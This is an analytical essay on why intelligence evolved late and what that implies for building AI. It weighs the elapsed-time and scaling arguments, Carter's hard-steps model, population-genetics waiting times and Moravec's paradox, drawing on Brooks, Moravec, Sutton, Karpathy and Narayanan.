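# Why intelligence evolved late: hard steps, the cost of brains, and the argument from rat brain to human brain

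## The argument and the timeline behind it

Human intelligence came late in the history of life. Microbes lived on Earth for some three billion years before animals appeared, animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before mammals appeared, and *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. Biologists would like to know why a trait that now looks so useful took so long to evolve. Astronomers care because the answer affects how many other planets they should expect to have intelligent inhabitants. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treat the evolutionary record as evidence about which parts of intelligence are difficult to build.

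The argument that some of these AI researchers draw from the record goes roughly like this:

1. A general learning brain, meaning one that can pick up many kinds of skill within a lifetime instead of inheriting them ready-made, took evolution a very long time to produce.
2. Small-brained mammals, such as rats, already had one.
3. The human brain is mostly more of the same.
4. The enlargement came late because big brains cost a lot and returned little in most ways of life, and not because a big brain is difficult to design.
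5. So anyone who can build the small version, and who does not bear those costs, can scale it up fairly easily.

Premise 1 rests on the *elapsed-time argument*, the inference that whatever took evolution longest was the most difficult. Premises 2 to 4 form the *scaling argument*, the claim that human intelligence is mainly an enlarged version of machinery that small-brained mammals already had. People tend to present the two together, but either could fail without the other, because how long the learning brain took to evolve doesn't settle whether the human version needed only greater size or also something new.

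Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on both AI forecasting and evolution, explained the scaling argument unusually fully in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Humans have brains more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and a longer childhood in which to learn. Shulman likens this to training a bigger AI model for longer. Most animals do better to put energy into digestion, immunity or reproduction than into a larger brain. In his account, human ancestors entered a self-reinforcing niche in which language and technology gave them more to learn and more people to learn it from, so extra brain tissue benefited them more than it would have benefited another species.

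He also calculates how a longer childhood reduces survival. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in every three months, its chance of surviving $t$ months is $2^{-t/3}$. Half the young survive a childhood of three months, but only 1 in 1,024 survives one of thirty months. Ten times as much learning time therefore cuts the number of animals that live to use what they learned by a factor of about 500. A company training an AI model doesn't face these exponential losses, because the cost of adding chips to a training run rises almost linearly. Premise 5 is based on this difference.

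### Brains, size and what "rat" stands for

A *neuron* is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other cells and, when enough arrive together, sends an electrical pulse to others. The *cerebral cortex* is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain and the part most involved in making new associations. According to Calvin's *The Emergence of Intelligence* (1994), the cortex is about two millimetres thick, and a human's, flattened out, would cover four sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet, a monkey's a postcard and a rat's a stamp. Calvin thought, however, that a purely quantitative explanation of human intelligence was incomplete. The *cerebellum* is a separate, densely packed structure at the back of the brain. It coordinates movement, among other things, and contains most of the human brain's neurons despite being only a small part of its mass.

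Bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, and biologists usually describe the relation with a *power law*, an equation of the form $y = ax^b$. Multiplying $x$ by a given factor always multiplies $y$ by a fixed factor, whatever the starting size. If brain mass rose as body mass to the power 3/4, for instance, an animal 16 times as heavy would have a brain 8 times as heavy. *Allometry* is the way one body measure changes with another.

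Allometry is a problem for any crude version of premise 3. According to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, Eugène Dubois, the discoverer of "Java man", reasoned that because a cow's brain is at least 200 times larger than a rat's and the cow doesn't seem any smarter, the part of brain size that merely keeps pace with the body should add nothing to intelligence. He looked instead at how far a species sits above or below the line relating brain size to body size. Whether or not that was the right correction, someone who says that the human brain is "more of the same" has to specify what it has more of, because brain mass alone isn't enough. Two candidates are brain size relative to the body and the number of neurons.

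The human and rat lineages split from a common ancestor about 80 million years ago, and both have been evolving since. "Rat brain" here is shorthand for the brain of a small-brained mammal, which the common ancestor presumably was. A living rat's brain is a good stand-in for that ancestor's only to the extent that it has kept the same basic organization.

Premise 2 depends on what such an animal could do. Bennett (2024) lists the abilities that appeared at successive stages of brain evolution, and grades the evidence for them from strong to still controversial. Trial-and-error learning, pattern recognition and spatial mapping appeared before mammals. Early mammals evolved a neocortex (the layered sheet that forms most of the cerebral cortex), and with it the ability to imagine an action before taking it, to learn from what would have happened if they had acted differently, and to remember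 particular episodes. These are many of the abilities one would want in a general learner, so the list somewhat supports premise 2.

Bennett's account supports premise 3 less well, because in it the brain did more than grow. He also credits early primates with new cortical areas and new direct connections from the motor cortex, along with imitation, anticipation of future needs and a grasp of what others think. He credits humans with language and a connection from the motor cortex to the larynx that he describes as unique. People on either side of premise 3 perhaps disagree mainly about how much these additions matter compared with the growth.

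### Three reasons for being late

A long delay can have several causes, and only some of them have anything to do with difficulty.

One possible reason intelligence evolved late is that it required a *hard step*, an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Brandon Carter, the physicist who introduced the idea, explained in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) that two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws of a die but hard to get in a dozen. (The average wait is 42 throws, and a dozen throws succeed about one time in four.) If human intelligence depended on a hard step, that step should have happened in a single lineage, at a date unrelated to changes in the environment, and most Earth-like planets should never get past it. Humans would still find the step in their own past. Shulman and Bostrom point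 out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers always see that intelligence evolved on their planet, however hard it was. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved can be observed from within.

The scaling argument depends on where the improbable step falls. If the step was the origin of cells or of brains, the argument survives, and Shulman remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people who build computers skip such a step anyway. A hard step between small-brained mammals and humans would defeat the argument. Carter's original list had two candidates for hard steps. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), one was a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", probably on the human line after it split from the chimpanzees',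 which would contradict the scaling argument.

Mills and colleagues prefer the explanation that new forms of life evolved late because the environment could not support them earlier. Their main example is oxygen. They estimate that low oxygen most likely ruled out complex cells and animals for the first 52% of Earth's history, and humans for the first 91%. If the environment caused the delay, new forms should appear fairly soon after conditions allow them, and often in several lineages at once, unless the first to arrive fills the niche and shuts the others out. We could not then infer from the long wait how hard a new form was to evolve. But oxygen can't fully explain when humans appeared, because it settled near modern levels about 400 million years ago and a human-like animal took another 400 million years to evolve.

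Under premise 4, intelligence evolved late because the benefits of a larger brain did not outweigh its demands on the body. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* puts the human brain at 2% of body weight but 20% of the calories burned at rest, and 65% in newborns. On this view, brains should grow wherever those demands fall or the benefits rise, in unrelated lineages and at scattered dates, and should stay small everywhere else. Growth should also be quick once it is advantageous, because it requires no new evolutionary innovation.

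The same economic reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants to hold all five premises. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer known for early essays on AI scaling, applies it to learning itself. An animal with a static niche or a short life does better if its genes wire in the answer than if it has to find the answer through a search that is unreliable and uses a lot of resources. But if general learning is rarely advantageous, it could have arrived late without being difficult to evolve, so its late arrival is no longer good evidence for premise 1.

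Large brains in several separate lineages would be evidence against an improbable step, but they would fit both of the other explanations. Distinguishing those two requires looking at when brains grew larger in each lineage. A change in the planet's atmosphere should affect many lineages at about the same time, whereas the net benefit of a larger brain depends on how each animal lives. All three explanations could also be true, each for a different part of the fossil record.

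### The dates

The early dates come partly from rocks and partly from *molecular clocks*, which estimate when two lineages separated from the number of genetic differences between their living descendants, using fossils to set the rate. The two methods give rather different dates for the origin of life. Westall (2025) describes tenuous signs of life in rocks 3.8 to 3.7 billion years old and abundant signs from 3.5 billion years ago onward. A recent molecular clock estimate places the last common ancestor of everything now alive between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago. The table uses 4.0 billion years ago as a working figure.

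*Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) places the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells that include animals, plants and fungi, between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. Its lineage had split from its closest known relatives among the archaea (a group of simple single-celled organisms) more than a billion years earlier, and it was acquiring complex features long before it took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. So at least part of the long interval looks like a slow build-up of these features rather than a wait for one lucky event.

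The table uses rounded conventional ranges for the first animals and all later rows. Ga means billions of years ago, and Ma means millions of years ago. Each interval is measured from the row above, and the shares assume that life began 4.0 billion years ago.

| Event | Working date | Range and main doubt | Interval (million years) | Share of life's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.55 Ga | 4.6–4.5 Ga | – | – |
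| Earliest life | 4.0 Ga | 4.3–3.5 Ga; clocks run earlier than rocks | 550 | before life |
| Eukaryotic cells (last common ancestor) | 1.75 Ga | 1.80–1.67 Ga; the lineage itself is much older | 2,250 | 56% |
| First animals and nervous systems | 600 Ma | 800–550 Ma; nerves rarely fossilise, and clocks run earlier than fossils | 1,150 | 29% |
| First mammals | 200 Ma | 225–165 Ma; depends on which fossils count as mammals | 400 | 10% |
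| Primate and rodent lines split | 80 Ma | 90–70 Ma; mostly from clocks | 120 | 3% |
| First primates | 65 Ma | 80–56 Ma; undisputed fossils only from about 56 Ma | 15 | 0.4% |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 7 Ma | 10–5 Ma | 58 | 1.5% |
| *Homo* | 2.8 Ma | 2.8–2.0 Ma; depends on which fossils count as *Homo* | 4.2 | 0.1% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.3 Ma | 0.35–0.2 Ma | 2.5 | 0.06% |
| Today | – | – | 0.3 | 0.008% |

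About 85% of life's history had passed before the first animals appeared, and only 2% has passed since the human and rat lineages split. Uncertainty in the dates doesn't change these figures much. The first is 77% if life began 3.5 billion years ago and animals appeared 800 million years ago, and 86% if life began 4.2 billion years ago and animals appeared 575 million years ago.

These are the numbers that make the elapsed-time argument look strong, but for the question about brains the 85% is the wrong figure to use. There were no neurons in that period. If the wait shows that something was difficult, the difficulty lay in cells and bodies, which AI researchers are not trying to build. The fairer comparison starts with the first nervous systems, about 600 million years ago, and here the result depends heavily on when one thinks the general learning brain was finished:

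- If the common ancestor of rats and humans was the first to have it, evolution spent 520 million years on the learning brain and 80 million on the rest, a ratio of more than six to one.
- If the first mammals had it, the figures are 400 million and 200 million, or two to one.
- The last common ancestor of mammals and birds lived about 320 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), which reports a long debate over whether both groups inherited their neural circuits for intelligence from it. If they did, and if those circuits amount to a general learning brain, that brain took 280 million years and the rest took 320 million.

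On the last of these dates the order of difficulty that premise 1 needs has disappeared.

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that squirrel-level intelligence arrived almost as soon as there was enough oxygen for animals, so the underlying algorithm might be quite simple. His dates are loose, since he put squirrel-level intelligence at about 600 million years ago, some 400 million years before the first mammals. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, thought it was hard to tell. Karpathy saw the two billion years in which bacteria produced nothing larger as a sign of a real bottleneck, and said he didn't know of an equivalent one between animals and intelligence.

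## Brooks, Moravec and Sutton: long evolution taken as a sign of difficulty

The elapsed-time argument entered AI through robotics. In the 1980s most AI researchers worked on reasoning, writing programs that proved theorems, played chess or planned actions from a written description of the world. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this was the wrong place to start, and in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he supported his view with a list of dates. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and photosynthetic plants a billion years later. The first fish and other vertebrates appeared only about 550 million years ago. The next steps came faster. Insects appeared 450 million years ago, reptiles 370 million, mammals 250 million, primates 120 million, the forerunners of the great apes 18 million, and humans in roughly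 their present form 2.5 million. Agriculture and writing came within the last 20,000 years, and expert knowledge within the last few hundred.

Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are fairly simple once an animal can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He inferred that moving and sensing were the harder part because they took up most of evolutionary history. Several of his dates are too old by current estimates (primates probably appeared nearer 65 million years ago), but correcting them makes the last stages look even quicker.

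Brooks concluded from these dates that researchers should build a complete but simple creature, something like an insect, get it working in the real world, and then add abilities. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a later study of the paper's influence, quotes the "very approximate hand waving model of evolution" behind his advice, in which things accrete over time and new layers may interfere with the ones below.

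Most of the time on Brooks's list passed before there were any animals, so it can't have gone into perfecting eyes and legs. Brooks might answer that single cells also sense and move, as bacteria do when they swim towards food. But if bacteria could do that early on, the two billion years that followed were a wait for something other than sensing and moving, such as complex cells or large bodies.

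### Hard to find and hard to match

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the difficulties of early robotics. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he recalled that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost at the first attempt. Around 1965 researchers began to connect computers to cameras and mechanical arms. Their computers were more powerful and their programs larger than those that had managed chess and calculus, but the systems needed luck to find and grab a bright block on a dark table. Shakey, a mobile robot of about 1970, took around an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The Stanford Cart, a robot from the same period, paused for about fifteen minutes before each one-metre move and needed five hours to cross a large room.

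Moravec generalized from this experience in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reproduces Moravec's explanation in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and humans have not yet mastered it. In his view, abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and only seems so because we are bad at it.

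*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* illustrates how poorly the human brain is organised for arithmetic. When a person does a sum by hand, tens of billions of neurons work to process about one digit a second. The same brain, rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform early computers a millionfold. Early computers looked impressive partly because their human competitors were so bad at arithmetic. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec compares calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are much easier to produce in a shallow pan.

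Brooks and Moravec make different claims, though people often cite them for the same point. Brooks claims that perceiving and acting are hard to discover, so evolution or engineers need a long time to find a first version that works. Moravec mainly claims that natural selection has improved the existing version for so long that a newcomer has to be extremely good to match it.

The time evolution took to reach a first working version of a skill is evidence of how hard the skill is to find, and the time it has spent refining the skill since then is evidence of how hard it is to match. A skill that appeared early therefore looks easy to find and hard to match. For example, animals had image-forming eyes in the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. That was fairly soon after the first animals appeared, and selection has worked on eyes ever since. Language came very late and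 has had little time for refinement, so by the same reasoning it should be hard to find and easy to match. Brooks concluded nearly the opposite from roughly the same dates.

The claims also differ in what would overcome the difficulty. Something hard to find needs a new idea, whereas something hard to match may only need more computing power. Moravec leaned towards the second view. He estimated that matching a human retina would take a billion operations a second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer of the time, and that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) put the best computer-controlled robots of the day level with the simpler invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible.

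The scaling argument requires that a general learning brain was hard for evolution to discover but fairly easy to extend. Even if Moravec is right about how polished animal vision and movement are, that doesn't settle whether the learning brain or the human additions to it were harder to discover.

### From forum threads to Sutton's squirrel

The argument has circulated for years in online discussions of AI, often in a shorter form than Brooks gave it. One forum commenter explicitly used time as a proxy for difficulty, based on three dates: life at 3.5 billion years ago, brains at 600 million and the split between humans and chimpanzees at 7 million. He inferred that enlarging brains a few thousand times was much easier than making the first one, and that the last threefold enlargement was much easier still. He thought dwarfism and gigantism show that nature can already resize brains, at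 least up to a point. He also cited the relatively small number of functional genetic changes between chimpanzees and humans, but admitted that some 35 million single-letter differences remain.

The person he was arguing with pointed out that whales have far larger brains than humans but aren't thought to be more intelligent. Perhaps growth only supplies raw material that other changes must make useful, in which case the difficulty of those changes matters too. He also doubted the argument from resizing. Injury and poor nutrition are common, so selection should favour brains that still work when they grow up small. It's less clear that selection ever favoured brains that work better when they grow unusually large.

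A commenter in another discussion guessed that "human intelligence minus rat intelligence" would be easier to understand and build than rat intelligence alone. A rat needs many neural structures, finely tuned over tens of millions of years, for behaviours it performs almost from birth. He argued that human intelligence can't be tuned this way because the same machinery lets people learn an enormous range of subjects. He also doubted that the human cortex's method would work well in a brain a hundred times smaller. His argument had little to do with when each kind of intelligence evolved. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each small unit of cortex does a similar calculation in rats and humans, and that humans need many more of these units, suitably connected. This second commenter also thought humans had many innovations outside the cortex, especially for social instincts, and expected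 these to be hard to understand but unnecessary for building a general intelligence.

I think this second argument weakens the first premise of the scaling case but supports the third. If a rat is hard to build because of its many instincts, then its general learning ability isn't the hard part, and an engineer who doesn't need the instincts could leave them out.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), holds the best-known recent version of the view. He told Patel in September 2025 that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "just a small veneer on the surface", much as *Mind Children* describes reasoning as the thinnest veneer of human thought.

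Sutton argued that humans are animals first, and that all animals learn by prediction and by trial and error. He didn't appeal to elapsed time. Patel objected with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody living in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, make the bait, kill the animal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders and make small changes. Sutton accepted this, but still thought of such copying as a small thing on top of basic learning. They disagree about how much of human ability comes from what other animals lack. Dates can't settle that, because an addition that came late and quickly could still account for most of what humans can do.

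Patel brought in the evolutionary timing when he retold Sutton's remark to his guest in the *Andrej Karpathy* episode of October 2025. He reported Sutton as saying that anyone who got to the squirrel would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence, which changed a statement about understanding into one about building. Patel's suggestion that the algorithm might be simple depended on placing squirrel intelligence right after the Cambrian explosion.

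The vertebrates of the Cambrian were small jawless fish, and the oldest known squirrels are about 36 million years old. Squirrel intelligence did not appear soon after the arrival of oxygen, so its timing is not evidence that the algorithm is simple.

Part of Patel's point still holds if we replace the squirrel with a fish. Trial-and-error learning is older than mammals, and early vertebrates probably had it. If that is what Sutton means by the core of intelligence, then the core evolved fairly soon after the first nervous systems. But then it was not especially hard to evolve, and anyone who still thinks a squirrel is much more capable than a fish has to explain what else evolved over the next several hundred million years.

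Karpathy was more cautious about the method. He allowed that the step to intelligence might have been "not too tricky", since animals have existed for only a few hundred million years, perhaps a tenth of Earth's lifespan. But he still found it surprising that evolution produced a creature that accumulates culture and knowledge. He would have expected animals to keep doing animal-like things, or to get stuck on bigger muscles. He also proposed counting how many times intelligence evolved separately, a test that doesn't require choosing a starting point for measuring time.

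### What a delay measures

Brooks, the first forum commenter and Patel all treat the length of a delay as a measure of how hard something was to discover. Population genetics gives a way to check this. Suppose that one particular mutation would improve an animal, and that it arises with probability $\mu$ per gene copy per generation. A population of $N$ breeding animals has $2N$ copies of each gene, so about $2N\mu$ new examples of the mutation arise in each generation. Chance eliminates most of them. If the mutation gives its carriers a reproductive advantage $s$ (so that $s = 0.01$ means 1% more offspring), each new example has a probability of about $2s$ of eventually spreading to the whole population. With generations $g$ years long, the expected delay until a successful example arises is roughly

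$$T \approx T_0 + \frac{g}{4N\mu s}$$

where $T_0$ is the time that passes before the mutation is any use at all.

Only $\mu$ has much to do with difficulty in an engineer's sense, since it is lower when fewer of the possible changes to the DNA would produce the improvement. The other quantities depend on the animal and its surroundings. For an ape-like population with $N = 10{,}000$, $g = 25$, $\mu = 10^{-8}$ and $s = 0.01$, the second term comes to 250,000 generations, or about 6 million years. A small mammal with a population of one million and two generations a year would wait about 1,250 years for the same mutation with the same advantage. The wait differs by a factor of 5,000, although the improvement is equally hard to design. If the advantage were ten times smaller, the apes would wait more than 60 million years.

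$T_0$ can make up most of the delay, for instance when the air holds too little oxygen or the disadvantages of a bigger brain outweigh its benefits. Evolving a bigger brain doesn't usually require waiting for one special mutation, because many genes affect brain size and any population already contains some variation. Selection for such a trait can begin as soon as the trait is beneficial, so $T_0$ may be nearly the whole delay.

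Natural selection works through births and deaths, so generations are arguably a better unit than years. The table counts the generations since the first animals along the line that led to humans. The generation lengths are rough guesses, and the first two rows in particular could easily be off by a factor of two.

| Stretch of time | Million years | Assumed generation | Generations | Share of years | Share of generations |
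|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First animals to first mammals | 400 | 1 year | 400 million | 67% | 75% |
| First mammals to the split between primates and rodents | 120 | 1 year | 120 million | 20% | 22% |
| That split to the split between humans and chimpanzees | 73 | 5 years | 15 million | 12% | 3% |
| Human and chimpanzee split to today | 7 | 25 years | 280,000 | 1.2% | 0.05% |

Counting in generations seems at first to support Brooks. The time before the primate and rodent lines split is 6.5 times as long as the time since if measured in years, but about 35 times as long if measured in generations. The last seven million years contain 280,000 generations, about 0.05% of the total.

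The small number of generations limits what could have evolved. With the ape-like figures above, 280,000 generations is about long enough to get one specified mutation. The waits for different useful mutations can overlap, so this doesn't limit humans to a single improvement. But a long chain of rare mutations, each useful only after the one before, would not have fitted into that time unless the advantages were much larger than 1%. The changes on the human line were probably few, strongly favoured, or based on existing variation. This is decent evidence against an elaborate redesign of the brain after the split from chimpanzees, but weaker evidence against one lucky change, which could have arisen in a single generation.

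The same recount is also a reason to doubt that generations measure difficulty well. The line leading to rats separated from ours 80 million years ago. At two generations a year, it has since had about 160 million generations, roughly ten times as many as the human line, and probably much larger populations. If evolving a large brain depended mainly on the number of attempts, rodents should have evolved one first. They did not, which suggests that selection rarely favoured larger brains in rodents. Shulman explains the delay in the same way.

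Brooks's argument also depends on when he starts counting. He measures each ability from the previous item on his list, so he counts only the few million years since the apes for language. That is reasonable if nothing before an ape could have begun to evolve language. If any social mammal could have, then evolution had up to 200 million years and thousands of lineages to work with, and only one of them ended up with language. The short interval on the human line would then be only the end of a much longer search. Which interval is correct depends on what language requires, and that is part of what we were trying to learn from the dates.

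### The order in which AI progressed

AI offers a partly independent test, because engineers have now produced some of these abilities. If skills that evolved long ago are hard to match, machines should have caught up with people first in the skills humans acquired recently.

To a large extent they have. In the interview with Sutton, Patel described AI systems that had gone from failing at basic mathematics to solving Olympiad-type problems, and coding agents whose designs were getting steadily better. But these systems lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use, which he supposed all mammals have. Sutton replied, "Moravec's paradox". Physical skill has also lagged. In January 2026, Narayanan gave soccer as an example of something easy for people but still hard for AI.

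Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, described one such delay to Patel. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project. In October 2025 he still considered the problem far from finished. He calls the work a "march of nines" because going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as reaching 90% did, and so does each further nine. In the terms used above, the engineers had found a way to drive by the first demonstrations, and have spent the decades since trying to match human drivers. But Karpathy expects the same march in serious software engineering, which is a recent skill, so the serious consequences of failure may explain the slow progress just as well as evolutionary age does.

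Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox and says nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead focus on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, because these make good challenges, and on tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, because automating them is useful. They ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups makes human and machine difficulty look negatively correlated whether or not they are.

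This criticism seems right if Moravec's paradox is taken as a law about all tasks. It is weaker against the evolutionary version, which covers only skills that natural selection has had a long time to refine. One could test that version by listing human abilities in the order they evolved and comparing that with the order in which machines reached them.

Vision would not fit easily on the list, although it is one of the oldest skills and researchers used to cite it as a standard example of the paradox. Programs became dramatically better at recognising objects in 2012 and 2013, well before programs could hold a fluent conversation. Narayanan notes that researchers had established most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. The breakthrough had to wait for graphics processors, the chips that later became standard for training AI, and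 for the idea of using them in this way. Recognising objects in photographs is only a small part of what an animal does with its eyes, so the case doesn't refute Moravec. But it suggests that, at least for this part of vision, having a workable design and matching human performance were separate problems, and that computing power solved the second. That fits Moravec's own estimates better than it fits Brooks's view that long evolution is a sign of a problem that is hard in principle.

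Narayanan suggests a rival explanation for the order of progress, which is that AI improves fastest where it can make millions of attempts and get immediate, accurate feedback. This is possible in chess but not in legal argument. It is also possible in much of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer or run the code, while a robot has to wait for the physical world and may break something. On this account, AI made progress in mathematics before housework because mathematics is easier to check, and the evolutionary age of each skill is a coincidence. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a recent human skill whose results are hard to check, which AI should master early if evolutionary age is what matters and late if feedback is. Narayanan thought in January 2026 that AI still could not replace human expertise in open-ended work such as law and scientific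 research. He might be wrong about how long that will last, but a persistent gap would count against evolutionary age as the explanation.

Moravec and Brooks both expected progress towards general AI to come from work on perception and movement, a practical prediction that looks mistaken. In the abstract of *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*, Moravec (1990) drew an analogy with natural evolution and called solving those problems for a mobile machine one of the best ways to arrive at general artificial intelligence. AI companies have instead built systems that write fluently and do advanced mathematics, without first building a machine with the physical competence of a rat.

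Language models don't necessarily show that Brooks was wrong to make reasoning depend on first being able to sense and act. They started with some of that foundation, because they learned from text by people who had bodies and who wrote a great deal about what happens when you drop, push or eat things. Karpathy told Patel that AI developers are building "ghosts" by imitating humans on the internet, a process very different from the one that made animals. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton put large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and complained that their weights (the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned) never change while people use them.

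The success of language models therefore supports the claim that recent human skills are easier to match than many old ones, though vision, an old skill, is a partial exception. It does not show which skills were harder to evolve in the first place, because language evolved with no examples to copy, while the developers of language models started with an enormous supply of them.

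## Carter's model of improbable steps

Every date in the evolutionary record comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so an observation selection effect may also have biased the delays. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) worked out how this bias affects the record.

Carter explained the problem with an analogy. Suppose wheat is disappearing from a barn, and you want to know whether mice or rats are to blame. You set a trap and catch a mouse. If the trap is too small to hold a rat, this is poor evidence for mice, because you would have caught a mouse either way. Similarly, the existence of intelligent life on Earth is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where it had evolved.

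### Three ways the times could compare

Carter started from a coincidence. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion. The first number depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within a factor of two or three of each other. He then asked how long evolution would take on average to produce observers on a planet like Earth if it had unlimited time. There are three possibilities:

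- The average is much shorter than the star's lifetime. Observers should then appear early, and we should find ourselves orbiting a young Sun. Carter could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed.
- The average is about the same as the star's lifetime. This fits the dates, but two unrelated processes would have to match by luck. Carter would consider it seriously only if there were convincing evidence against the other two.
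- The average is much longer than the star's lifetime. Most stars then burn out before any observers evolve. The few planets that do produce observers must do so while the star is still burning, and nothing favours the very start of that period, so an arrival well into the star's life is what one should expect.

Carter took the third. It implies that civilizations are exceedingly rare even if planets like Earth are common.

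His case against the second possibility depends on how wide a range of averages one considers beforehand. Suppose the average could be anything from a million years to $10^{20}$ years, with every tenfold range equally likely. There are fourteen such ranges, so the chance that the average falls in the one around the Sun's lifetime is about 7%. With good reason to think that the average lies between 1 and 100 billion years, one would put that chance at about a half, and the third possibility would lose most of its advantage. The case against the first possibility fails if something did delay evolution, as Mills and colleagues believe low oxygen did.

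Carter also had to explain why evolution was so slow, because natural selection can work fast. He calculated that with an advantage of about 1%, selection could greatly change a human population within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. Steady selection towards humans would have been tens of thousands of times faster than actual evolution. But selection only favours whatever helps at the moment, and conditions keep changing. He therefore treated progress towards observers as a series of steps, each with some chance of happening in any given period. That chance depends on how widely useful the first crude version is. A simple light detector helps almost any animal, so eyes should evolve quickly. The beginnings of a wing are usually a burden, and only a few lineages have evolved flight. As far as Carter knew, no organism has evolved a freely turning wheel.

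If premise 4 of the scaling case is right, most animals are better off without a bigger brain, just as most are better off without wings, though most benefit from eyes. Evolving a bigger brain can therefore be a hard step in Carter's sense even if the design is simple.

### From rare steps to even spacing

Let $T$ now be the length of the habitability window, and suppose that observers require $n$ hard steps in a fixed order. Once step $i$ becomes possible, it has a constant chance $\lambda_i$ of occurring per unit of time, so the average wait for it is $1/\lambda_i$. For a hard step, this wait is much longer than $T$, so $\lambda_i T$ is much less than 1.

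With one step, the chance of having completed it by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very nearly $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. Twice the time gives twice the chance. With $n$ steps the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{all done by } t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \, t^n}{n!}$$

The $n!$ appears because $n$ independent events can occur in $n!$ different orders, and only one of those orders works. The important factor is $t^n$, because with four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is sixteen times as likely to produce observers.

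Now keep only the planets that finish by time $T$, since these are the only ones with anybody on them. Dividing by the chance of finishing by $T$ gives

$$P(\text{all done by } t \mid \text{all done by } T) = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

and the rates have cancelled out. The average finishing time under this distribution is $nT/(n+1)$, which leaves $T/(n+1)$ of the window unused.

On the successful planets, every possible set of dates in the right order is equally likely. The dates are distributed like $n$ points marked at random on a line of length $T$ and numbered from left to right. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces, and by symmetry each piece has the same average length, $T/(n+1)$. With four steps and a window of 5 billion years, the average dates are 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years after the start, which leaves an average of 1 billion years after the last step.

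In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) showed that when several hard steps are all completed in the time available, they take about the same average time, even if some are much harder than others. His example is someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the hour nearly always runs out first. In the rare cases where all five open in time, according to *great filter*, the first two take an average of 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours. The last two take 0.24 hours each, although one normally takes ten times as long as the other, and an average of 0.24 hours is left at the end.

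Because the rates cancel, making one step a thousand times harder cuts the number of successful planets by a factor of a thousand but doesn't change when the steps tend to occur on the planets that remain. It reduces early and late successes in the same proportion. If each of four steps has an average wait of ten windows, about four planets in a million will complete them all, compared with about four in ten billion if each wait is a hundred windows. Observers on either kind of planet would find the same spacing between steps in their fossil record.

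This undermines the elapsed-time argument, and more accurate dates wouldn't help. Easy steps still usually happen quickly, so a very quick change was probably easy. But if a step was hard, we can't tell how hard from the length of the wait. If complex cells took 2 billion years and some later hard step took 500 million, we can't conclude that complex cells were four times as difficult, or even that they were more difficult.

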